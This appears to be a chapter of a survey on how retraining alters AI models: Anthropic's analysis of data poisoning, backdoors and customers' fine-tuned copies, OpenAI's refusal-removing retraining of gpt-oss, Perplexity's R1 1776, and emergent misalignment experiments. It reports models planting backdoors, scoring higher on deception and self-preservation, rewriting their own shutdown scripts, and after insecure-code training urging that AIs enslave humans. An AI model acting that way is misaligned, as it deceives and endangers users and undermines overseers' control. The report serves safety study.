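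The company applied this rule to Claude Opus 4.1, an update it expected to behave much like Opus 4. It still ran a lightweight audit before extending the pilot's conclusions to the new model. It decided that the pilot didn't cover Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, partly because both had become better at recognising tests.

A customer's fine-tuning would often meet the first condition for a patch, since it needs little computing power. The second is harder to meet, because fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals even when the data is harmless. An untested copy therefore shouldn't be assumed to meet it.

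### Tampering before release

The February report discusses human attackers as part of Anthropic's argument from its track record. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals because earlier Claude models had shown no sign of them in wide use, and Opus 4.6 was similar to its predecessor in training and ability. This assumes that similar training produces similar models, but Anthropic acknowledged that data poisoning (secretly altering the training data) or other deliberate sabotage of training could substantially change a model's alignment. It has safeguards against such sabotage, but said it couldn't definitively rule it out.

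Poisoned data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. Anthropic expected backdoors to be especially hard to catch in tests. It also thought its other safeguards might work less well against a competent attacker, who could train detailed instructions into the model about what to do and how several copies should coordinate. It wasn't sure how much such instructions would help, since the model would still face situations the attacker hadn't foreseen.

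The same worry applies to government use of Claude. Anthropic has little insight into how officials use the model, so it is harder to design realistic tests that would expose an adversary's backdoor. Anthropic had seen no successful attack of this kind and thought one unlikely.

In April Anthropic counted poisoning among several sources of misalignment. In one, which it called direct misalignment, training data rewards a specific bad behaviour and the model repeats it in use. Anthropic's examples were a backdoor from poisoned data and a model that learns to cheat on programming tests. An attacker causes the backdoor and a badly designed exercise causes the cheating, but it grouped them because both behaviours come from the training data.

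This is a change from the pilot. Its scope clause would have excluded the case, because somebody who sabotages Claude's training surely plays a central role in whatever follows. The pilot's pathway on poisoned data was about poisoning by Claude itself.

### Tampering after release

The February report discusses outsiders who change Claude after release mainly in another section, on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic listed eight ways someone might get sustained help from Claude with such a weapon, and redacted one. In the fifth, a person steals the weights to get a private model without the company's strongest safeguards. In the sixth, a thief makes and distributes a version without safeguards, and someone else uses it. Anthropic thought both were unlikely because stealing the weights would be very hard for most attackers, and a thief who shared them widely would also have to keep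 Anthropic from noticing and shutting the copy down.

Anthropic had removed some material from the training data to make its models less dangerous. It considered it plausible that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could undo this by fine-tuning.

In all of these cases the thief wants Claude's knowledge, and any retraining is a way to get at it. A different thief might want to change what Claude favours. Anthropic mentioned this possibility when discussing AI that automates research, warning that future attacks could lead to models being deliberately misused or "given malign goals". It didn't assess how likely this was or what would follow. Its low rating for that part of the report depends on Opus 4.6 not being capable enough to automate research.

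A foreign intelligence service that wanted to slant the advice a ministry gets from its AI system could poison Anthropic's training data and wait for the ministry to adopt the next Claude. Or it could steal Claude's weights, retrain them and trick the ministry into installing the result. The officials would get the same bad advice either way. In February, Anthropic treated the first plan as a possible failure of alignment, which its audits might catch. Its defence against the second was to prevent the theft, but it said its security wasn't designed to stop sophisticated insiders or states with the most advanced methods.

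Both plans involve people who mean harm and a model with values that nobody at Anthropic chose. Poisoning changes the model that Anthropic will run and sell, so anyone assessing that model has to consider it, whereas retraining a stolen model changes only a copy that runs on somebody else's machines.

The two parts of the report overlap in one case. If Claude copied its own weights out of the company, Anthropic would count this as sabotage, but it pointed out that criminals might then steal the weights from wherever Claude had put them. That would add to the risk of misuse even if Claude failed to operate independently.

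### Customers' fine-tuned copies

Customers can fine-tune Claude through Anthropic's service without stealing or sabotaging it. An appendix to the February report sorts Anthropic's models into groups, one of which consists of models that the company or its customers have fine-tuned. The appendix describes this group's capability as "Presumably similar to underlying base models" and its alignment as "Not evaluated".

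The February report therefore does not assess the alignment of customers' fine-tuned models. Its public text also does not assess stolen weights that someone has retrained to have new values. Neither case is among the pilot's nine pathways or the six from April.

Anthropic does run some checks on customers' models, which it described alongside its safeguards against weapons. It filters the training data for harmful content and runs an automated evaluation meant to ensure the model remains harmless. It turns these checks off for a very limited number of customers, after individual negotiation and only for especially low-risk uses. If the accounting firm had used this service, the evaluation might well have caught its copy's weaker refusals. It's less clear that a check on harmlessness would reveal a new tendency to deceive people.

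Anthropic has found side effects like these in its own modified models. For the February report it ran short alignment assessments of two lightly fine-tuned versions of Claude. One was a Claude Opus model that refuses very little and that the company uses to test dangerous capabilities. When grading other models' behaviour, it was much more tolerant of cooperation with harmful requests. It scored modestly higher on deception, self-preservation and intent to sabotage, though still within the very low range of recent Claude models. It was also significantly more willing to go along with instructions that described it as having already escaped with its weights.

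The other was Claude Gov, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for US national-security customers. Anthropic had fine-tuned it to refuse less in classified government work. It also cooperated with some kinds of misuse that the company hadn't meant to allow, but its scores for deception and sabotage changed little or not at all.

Anthropic saw no serious concern about sabotage in either case. This is some reassurance about light fine-tuning, if two models from an expert developer are a fair guide to what customers produce. But the developer set out to change refusals and also changed other tendencies, which it knew only because it tested for them.

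### The August report and METR's review

The misalignment part of the August report, now titled "Misalignment in high-stakes settings", has eight numbered claims. Anthropic again considered use outside the company, which it had left out in April, and judged catastrophic harm from it unlikely compared with harm from internal use. The eighth claim, "Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low", gets less than a page. The August misalignment case therefore includes misalignment that someone creates on purpose, which the pilot's scope clause would have excluded. In its ordinary sense, "deliberately engineered misalignment" covers both poisoning a training set and retraining a stolen model.

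METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" and say they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They define the scope of their review but don't address which threats Anthropic ought to cover. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact passages. It redacted nothing, and METR didn't change any conclusions in response to the company's comments.

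### How far the narrow scope is justified

Anthropic can vouch for the copy of Claude it runs because it can audit, monitor and withdraw that copy, but it can't do any of this with a stolen one. Anyone assessing every copy that people might make would have to guess what data they would use to retrain it, and probably couldn't conclude much.

Safeguards against theft also work regardless of the thief's purpose. The February report describes limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems and a rule that a second employee must approve access to the weights. Both hinder someone who wants to change Claude's values as much as someone who wants help with a weapon, so discussing theft under misuse, as Anthropic does, makes little difference to preventing it.

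Anthropic's risk reports are about catastrophes, and the company argued that many of its models pose little risk of causing one, roughly regardless of their alignment, because they are weak or little used. Its customers' fine-tuned models are both weak and little used. Anthropic has also tried to create misaligned models for research, and small changes to its normal training didn't readily produce one with a consistent or well-hidden dangerous goal.

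In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 as low because of the model's limited abilities, its alignment and the company's safeguards. A copy fine-tuned by a customer should keep those limits more reliably than it keeps the alignment, since training on a few thousand documents is unlikely to make a weak model very capable. This will be less reassuring as the models that customers can fine-tune become more capable.

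When a customer who means no harm fine-tunes a model, any resulting harm is hard to classify as misuse or misalignment. An insurer might fine-tune Claude Haiku 4.5 on years of letters to policyholders and end up with a copy that is more likely to mislead people. The insurer isn't an attacker, so this doesn't belong with misuse. The misalignment case doesn't cover it either, because Anthropic didn't assess the copy's alignment. A filter for harmful training data would let the letters through, because no single letter is harmful.

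In April Anthropic described this mechanism as a risk in its own training. It used the term "proxy misalignment" for bad behaviour that a model learns from unbalanced data in which each example may look harmless. One of its examples was the difficulty of teaching a model when to refuse. Anthropic classed this kind of misalignment as undetectable in the training data, which suggests that the behaviour of the insurer's copy would need to be tested. It expected the results to be less severe than with other kinds of misalignment because it saw no reason for the behaviour to be consistent or strategic.

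Anthropic considered whether subtly poisoned data could corrupt a future Claude, and argued that ordinary training on clean data would make this difficult. A customer's copy is more exposed in this respect, because the customer's fine-tuning is usually its last training and there may be no later training on clean data to counteract any poisoning.

For catastrophic risk, the narrow scope still seems defensible while customers can retrain only weaker models and give the copies little power. But Anthropic has not shown that these copies keep the original model's values. It doesn't evaluate them because they can't do much damage, and that reason would no longer hold if it sold fine-tuning for a model as capable as Mythos Preview. Under Anthropic's own rule about newly fine-tuned models, each copy that came into wide use would then need an audit.

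## Deliberate retraining: gpt-oss and R1 1776

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't audit the copies that other people make, but before release it can make a dangerous copy itself and measure how dangerous it is. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI retrained the larger model as a hostile user might.

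Six months earlier, the search company Perplexity had retrained R1, an open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, to answer questions on subjects that China censors. It called the result R1 1776. Perplexity meant no harm and DeepSeek's licence allowed the change, but the retrained model did what DeepSeek had apparently trained R1 not to do.

### How OpenAI imitated an attacker

Developers of earlier open models usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues thought this useful but flawed, because a determined attacker will modify the released version. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied the release, therefore calls for tests of "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model".

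Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who has technical skill, can gather specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This attacker might train the model to stop refusing, and might then train it in a dangerous subject. The researchers did both, using OpenAI's best training methods. They noted that harmless training in general science or computer security could also produce dangerous skills, so their study of deliberate attacks has some bearing on accidents.

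OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. The study left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was far from the level that worries OpenAI and a little extra training seemed unlikely to get it there. For the other two, the study tested whether a retrained copy would reach the level OpenAI calls "High". In biology, a model at that level can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat.

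Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a retrained model that did no better was probably below High too. The comparison with the open models showed how much the release would add to what an attacker could already download.

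### What the retrained copy could do

The retraining brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while largely preserving the model's general abilities.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four biology benchmarks run by OpenAI | One point better on one, worse on the rest | Generally the best, often by a small margin |
| Four biology tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |
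| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

Testing only the released version of a model can be misleading, as it was on Gryphon Free Response, a biology benchmark of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained copy beat the human experts' score of roughly 20%. Some of the copy's gains in biology came from new skill and some from its willingness to answer. The copy still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness.

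Retraining improved hacking much less. The original model had never refused the hacking challenges, so there were no refusals to remove, and training on 264 practice challenges raised its score on the professional ones by less than the margin of error. Most of the failures had little to do with security, as the model managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional challenges, which would probably deter an attacker who has to stay hidden on a live system.

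OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the retrained copies did not reach High in either field. The results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

The real worst case could be somewhat worse than this. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little specialist data, gave the model simple tools, and didn't try putting back the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. But they also didn't retrain the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do without gpt-oss. They warned against relying only on comparisons with existing models. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of releases could reach a High level without any one of them seeming like a big step.

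### Ability without inclination

All of these tests measured what the copy could do when asked. Removing a model's refusals changes its values, but the study treats refusals mainly as an obstacle between the attacker and the model's knowledge. It reports no tests of whether the copy had become more deceptive, more resistant to being switched off, or more likely to give harmful advice to people who hadn't asked for it.

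This was a reasonable choice because the attacker in this threat model decides what the copy does, but it leaves a gap. When Anthropic tested a Claude Opus model that refuses very little, it also found modestly higher scores for deception and self-preservation. The retrained gpt-oss may have changed in similar ways, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI hasn't released those copies.

Worst-case testing also suits capabilities better than values. If a well-funded team with excellent methods can't train a model beyond a certain level in biology, a weaker team probably can't either, so one serious attempt provides evidence about every copy anyone might make. No similar limit applies to values, because a capable team that wanted a bigoted or servile model could probably train one.

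### Precautions for open releases in 2026

Some developers now try to make open models less useful to attackers from the start. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced that it had removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and planned to publish the model's weights by 4 November. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company kept the model's general coding skills and said it aimed not to publish weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability.

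In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had argued for filtering training data in this way. Safety training mostly suppresses dangerous knowledge but leaves it in the weights, so someone who removes the refusals can recover it. Filtering keeps the model from learning the material, so there is nothing to recover when the refusals are removed.

Later evidence on filtering is mixed. OpenAI cut several biological datasets by about half for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had no such cut. This doesn't refute O'Brien and colleagues, because halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing it. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* challenges filtering more directly. It reports that in models trained on DNA and protein sequences, harmful knowledge may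 survive filtering in the inner layers, where common techniques can recover it.

*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* accepts that protections are improving but argues they are still alarmingly easy to get around. Researchers usually measure a protection by how much hostile retraining it withstands. Retraining takes engineering skill, which keeps some attackers out. But AI agents can increasingly supply that skill, so an attacker with a good enough agent mainly needs money.

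DeepSeek has gone furthest in setting out conditions for publishing weights. On 3 December 2026 it released a 12-page summary of its risk policy, which *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes. DeepSeek gives each model a separate rating for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
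| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

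This partly addresses Wallace and colleagues' worry about a series of small steps, because any model that would raise the level of open models must first pass an analysis of its absolute risk. But the analysis depends on expert judgement and has no fixed numerical limits.

DeepSeek also evaluates a model's tendencies, along with its capabilities and the effectiveness of safeguards, according to ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). DeepSeek's reason is that a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so is a different case from one that does have that tendency, Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

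Before it publishes any weights, DeepSeek will test the model without the filters used on its own servers, because downloads don't include them. In November the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and in 12% with them.

DeepSeek tests its model without filters but leaves the weights unchanged. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) says the test reflects how people could run a downloaded model. It covers someone who uses the weights as released, but not someone who retrains them. OpenAI's study tested a retrained copy but did not examine the tendencies DeepSeek looks at. To learn how hostile retraining affects those tendencies, a developer would need to test for them in a retrained copy.

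### What Perplexity changed in R1

R1 avoided questions that other companies' models answered freely, about Taiwan, the Tiananmen Square protests or Chinese leaders. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, call this "local censorship", meaning it reflects one developer's policies rather than standards the industry shares, such as refusing to explain how to build a bomb.

To study R1's censorship, researchers collected 10,030 English questions, about 90% of them from Reddit and Twitter. They removed any question that at least one of three other companies' models classified as unsafe, and kept only those that R1 censored. For 97% of these questions, R1 skipped its usual visible reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. It refused outright to answer the rest.

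R1 did this even when people ran it on their own computers, so the behaviour came from the weights and not only from filters on DeepSeek's website. Yet the weights also seem to have contained much of the censored information. Naseh and colleagues found a way to prompt the unmodified R1 into giving full answers to almost 98% of the questions. R1 also readily summarised and translated censored articles.

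Perplexity wanted to use R1 in its own products. It identified about 300 censored topics, assembled 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained R1 further on those prompts. According to eWeek, the name 1776 stands for a commitment to freedom of information.

Perplexity tested R1 1776 on over 1,000 further examples in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges estimated how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. Perplexity also compared it with the original model on general benchmarks, including two in mathematics, and concluded that the change had "no impact on its core reasoning capabilities". In the model card, Perplexity describes R1 1776's answers as unbiased, accurate and factual.

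### How R1 1776 did in other people's tests

Naseh and colleagues asked R1 1776 their 10,030 questions and found no censorship in any of its answers, so the retraining achieved its main aim.

Naseh and colleagues also tested accuracy, asking two OpenAI models whether R1 1776 or the original R1, prompted in their special way, had given the more factual answer to each of a sample of 600 questions. One model preferred the original in 58% of cases and the other in 62.5%. In one example, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 protests and a co-author of the manifesto Charter 08. A judge also compared both models' answers with those of another OpenAI model, which Naseh and colleagues treated as relatively unbiased, and found the original R1's answers closer 70% of the time.

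These figures don't show that Perplexity made R1 less truthful overall. Naseh and colleagues compared R1 1776 with their own rival method, and all the judges were AI models, whose preference for one answer doesn't measure how many errors the other contained. Closeness to an OpenAI model is also an odd measure of neutrality. Still, the Qin Yongmin example is a plain error on the kind of subject that Perplexity had trained the model to discuss.

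Microsoft made its own version of R1 soon afterwards and compared it with Perplexity's. The model card for this version, *MAI-DS-R1*, lists about 350,000 multilingual training examples on topics with reported biases, plus 110,000 on safety and when to refuse. Microsoft tested the models on 3,300 prompts about blocked topics in 11 languages. Its model answered 99.3% of them (Microsoft wrote "blocked", evidently by mistake), the same as R1 1776. In a test with 320 queries, its model also produced less harmful content than R1 or R1 1776. R1 1776 did significantly worse than Microsoft's model on mathematics problems in Chinese, a result Microsoft called a regression.

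Microsoft was promoting a competing product, so its comparison deserves some caution. But the Chinese mathematics result is specific enough for others to check, and it qualifies Perplexity's statement that reasoning had not suffered. The result seems a plausible side effect of retraining a model on sensitive Chinese subjects, though Microsoft didn't establish the cause.

### Whose intentions count

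The attacker in OpenAI's study intends harm, controls the retraining and gets a copy that serves the attacker's purposes. This is misuse by any ordinary definition, including Google DeepMind's, which counts modifying a model as a way of using it. OpenAI's own retraining was not misuse, because OpenAI was the original developer, meant to prevent harm and didn't release the copies.

Researchers don't always distinguish misuse from misalignment. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues use "misalignment" for an adversary's deliberate removal of a model's safety training. The word fits the model's condition afterwards, but an assessor who searches the literature for it will find studies of attackers alongside studies of models that become misaligned without an attacker.

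The three tests for a retrained copy give different results for R1 1776. Nobody intended harm, so it isn't misuse. Perplexity controlled the retraining and is responsible for it. Its answers fit Perplexity's idea of a good one, which conflicts with DeepSeek's, so the copy is misaligned only if DeepSeek's intentions are the standard.

Even DeepSeek's intentions are partly inferred. Naseh and colleagues think that design choices in training probably produced the censorship, but they couldn't see how DeepSeek trained the model. DeepSeek also published R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute it, according to ConductAtlas' *DeepSeek Model License*. So DeepSeek apparently wanted R1 to avoid certain subjects, but also allowed other people to undo this. The licence entitled Perplexity to change the model, but the changed copy still departs from DeepSeek's design.

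Calling R1 1776 misaligned on these grounds would be rather silly. Perplexity said openly what it was changing, and people who chose the copy presumably wanted the change. Perplexity's stated aim is a better standard, and by that standard the copy succeeds at answering questions but falls short where it invents facts. Google DeepMind's definition of misalignment would also require harm, not just a departure from the designers' wishes. An assessor can't settle what counts as harm here by examining the weights, since Chinese officials might well object to a model that discusses Taiwanese independence, while Perplexity would consider it harmful to avoid the subject.

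### Ordinary product development

Perplexity could fairly reply that it was just building a product and that no risk category needs to cover this. Its team wrote that it was "not able to make use of R1's powerful reasoning capabilities" without first dealing with the bias and censorship. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of an investor who asks what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to Nvidia's share price and gets little help from a model that avoids the subject. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* likewise treats the change as a way to make a Chinese model more useful abroad. Microsoft, a reputable company, did much the same thing.

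This reply is mostly right. Open models are meant to be adapted, and a list of risks that included every adapted product would be too long to be useful. Wallace and colleagues come close to this mistake when they discuss how malicious actors could train away refusals, because they cite R1 1776 among the existing "uncensored" models, next to copies that others made with much less specific aims. They don't accuse Perplexity of anything, but "uncensored" covers both a model that will discuss Tiananmen Square and one that will help with a weapon.

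The term "product development" describes why someone changed a model but reveals very little about what the model became. Naseh and colleagues showed this by adding censorship to a model instead of removing it. They trained a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 ordinary examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The resulting model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores on three reasoning benchmarks barely fell, and the censorship spread to sensitive subjects that the added examples hadn't covered.

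A company could do this on purpose and sell the result as a model adapted to a local market. It would have the same legal permission as Perplexity and might be just as convinced it was doing nothing wrong. Standard benchmarks wouldn't reveal the change. Customers of either company need to know which tendencies changed and who checked, whether or not anyone calls the product a risk.

Perplexity handled disclosure better than most retrainers. It announced the change, explained it and published the weights, which made it easier for others to study the model. They then reported weaknesses that Perplexity's account hadn't mentioned. A company that retrains a model for internal use doesn't get this outside scrutiny.

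### What unchanged originals guarantee

OpenAI assumed that people would change gpt-oss's weights. In a web summary, *gpt-oss model card*, it acknowledged that others would "make and implement their own decisions" about safety. It justified publishing the model by arguing that no likely retraining would make it dangerous enough in biology or hacking to reach OpenAI's High threshold.

That argument can hold for copies that OpenAI will never see, which is an advantage over the argument from frozen weights. But it becomes less reliable over time, because attackers will get better data, tools and AI assistants while the published weights stay the same. The ceiling that OpenAI measured in August 2025 may therefore be too low for later attackers. The argument also applies only to capabilities. It doesn't show that the gpt-oss copies now in use still have the values OpenAI gave them, and the study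 found that removing the refusals was feasible, at least for a skilled team.

Hostile retraining may erase differences in safety between models. Zhang and colleagues retrained four open models with harmful data. Beforehand, the models differed considerably in how well they resisted different kinds of harmful request, but afterwards they mostly had similar weaknesses. One of the four, Google's Gemma 2, resisted several kinds of retraining but not all.

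R1 1776 is a harder case for the frozen-weights argument because no attacker was involved. Naseh and colleagues chose 10,030 questions that R1 censored, and R1 1776 censored none of them. DeepSeek could truthfully have said that R1's values hadn't drifted, even though a retrained copy that handled political questions very differently was available to anyone about a month after R1 came out. An assessor who asked only about malicious retraining would have recorded no change.

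Other people made further changes to Perplexity's model. At one point, the Hugging Face page for R1 1776 showed 11 models fine-tuned from it and 57,030 downloads in a month.

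## Accidental retraining: the insecure-code experiments

OpenAI's researchers and Perplexity each got roughly the change they wanted in how a model answered, but fine-tuning can also produce changes that nobody intended. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an extreme case, which they named emergent misalignment. They trained models on a narrow programming task, and the models began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Nature* published a version of the study in January 2026.

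### Six thousand pieces of bad code

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, among other models, on about 6,000 examples. In each, a user asks for Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, explained in a 2025 talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, that the user seems to be a novice who might well use the code and that the assistant never mentions the hole.

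After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code about 80% of the time, as intended, according to Scimex's *AIs behaving badly*. But when someone asked for its thoughts on humans and AI, it sometimes answered that AIs should enslave humans. It also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice, and suggested to a user fed up with their husband that having him killed could be a fresh start.

On a small set of such questions, the retrained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. One expert in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026) said the rate reached about 50% in newer and more capable models. Another said small models changed little.

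The 20% figure depends heavily on the choice of questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that it comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. That is still a high rate of malicious answers to ordinary questions, but it is less than a third of 20%.

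### What the comparison models show

Betley and colleagues also trained several comparison models, and these are probably the most informative part of the study.

| Training data | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
| --- | --- |
| Insecure code that the user didn't ask for | About 20% in GPT-4o |
| Secure code in reply to the same requests | Practically none |
| The same insecure code, which the user requests for a legitimate purpose such as teaching | Practically none |
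| Examples of complying with harmful requests | Practically none |
| Insecure code only when a trigger phrase appears | Only when the trigger phrase appears |

The secure-code model's results rule out training on code as the cause. The teaching model's training data contains exactly the same assistant answers as the original experiment, and only the users' messages differ, so the flawed code can't be enough by itself to produce the effect. Betley and colleagues hypothesized that the teaching request gives the assistant an innocent reason for writing bad code, which it lacks when it gives that code to a novice without mentioning the flaws.

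In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found that the teaching data is less harmless than it had seemed. After training GPT-4.1 on it, they asked the usual questions and got almost no misaligned answers. When they put the same questions inside a message about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. A model trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same message, so the classroom wording alone didn't cause the increase. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%. In GPT-4.1, then, the teaching context seems to have limited the misalignment to certain situations more than it prevented it.

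The format of the data matters too. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average. The assistant's apparent motive may explain why the two insecure-code datasets had such different effects, but it can't explain this difference, because the motive is the same in both formats.

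### Why the harm spreads

Evans suggested that training on insecure code can push an assistant towards malice because a malicious assistant is much more likely than a well-meaning one to write undisclosed security holes. Each training step makes the example answers more probable, so it can also make the assistant slightly more malicious. The model could fit the examples by being malicious only about code, but every example shows bad behaviour, so nothing in the training keeps its behaviour good elsewhere.

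Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a shift inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features (2.1 million in this case). They picked out 1,000 features that had become more active after fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened features to see how the answers changed.

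The feature with the clearest effect responds most strongly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and turning it down suppressed such answers in the retrained copies. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm.

On this account, a model learns to imitate many characters from the text it first trains on, and some of them are nasty. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a nasty character because a model imitating that character is more likely to give such advice, and the model then takes on the character's other behaviour too. A 2026 post, *Emergent Misalignment and the Anthropic Dispute*, favours a similar theory called the persona selection model, which treats each training example as evidence about what sort of assistant would have written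 it.

Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations. The retrained model tended to give more harmful answers to prompts closer to that data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They found no such pattern when they simply instructed a model to play an evil character.

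Another experiment tested the idea that all misaligned models share one internal direction. Researchers extracted the direction from a copy of a model trained on insecure code and removed it from another copy trained on bad medical advice. If both copies had acquired the same evil persona, the second copy's misalignment should have dropped, but it rose.

This seems to be good evidence against a single switch from a good character to a bad one. It's weaker evidence against the account of Wang and colleagues, who had found that different datasets activate different mixtures of features. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only in some contexts. If so, the harm would also be worst on prompts that resemble the training data.

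### Repairs, and what they leave behind

Further training largely reversed the damage. Wang and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4o on secure code after it had been trained on insecure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with programming, worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours were still slightly more common after a longer run than they had been before the insecure-code training.

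Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw an even faster recovery but then found a problem with their data. They trained an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, on risky financial advice and then on sound advice. About 40 sound examples seemed to reverse the misalignment, and even to protect the model when they trained it on risky advice again. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again. They tested only one model, and Wang and colleagues' repair may not have had this flaw, but the result is still a good reason to compare answer lengths before accepting that a model has recovered quickly.

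A copy can also pass the usual tests after a repair and keep the fault. Dubiński and colleagues examined three common remedies:

- **Diluting the bad data with good data.** When insecure code made up a fifth of the training examples, GPT-4o gave hardly any misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers asked for answers in the form of a Python string, 22.3% were misaligned.
- **Training on good data afterwards.** After 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation, the rate was close to zero on the standard questions and 0.41% with the Python format.
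- **Inoculation prompting.** Developers add an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, then remove it before people use the model. This worked on the standard questions, but an innocent instruction to be "truth-seeking" could bring the misalignment back.

They also made a dataset of recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. GPT-4o trained on it behaved normally when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. All three remedies still reduced misalignment overall, so they're worth using, but a clean result on standard questions isn't enough to show that a repaired copy is free of misalignment.

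Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training sooner. They saved copies of each model at intervals and found that models mostly learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. It worked less well for reckless medical advice, where misalignment appeared early and they could never avoid it while keeping that much of the skill.

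The researchers found the safe stopping point by comparing each model with an otherwise identical model trained on secure code. A company that doesn't know its data is bad won't have that second model, so it would have to test for misalignment directly at several points during training. OpenAI's fine-tuning service didn't give the researchers access to intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they instead lowered the learning rate, which makes each training step smaller. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

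### Replications and newer models

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but not in most open models. They trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned both times, and three others did so once. Because these first two models are both very large, Schreiber and Goldstein concluded that larger models are more vulnerable. But all 12 became misaligned when trained on the medical data, so the low count with insecure code seems to be due as much to the code as to the models.

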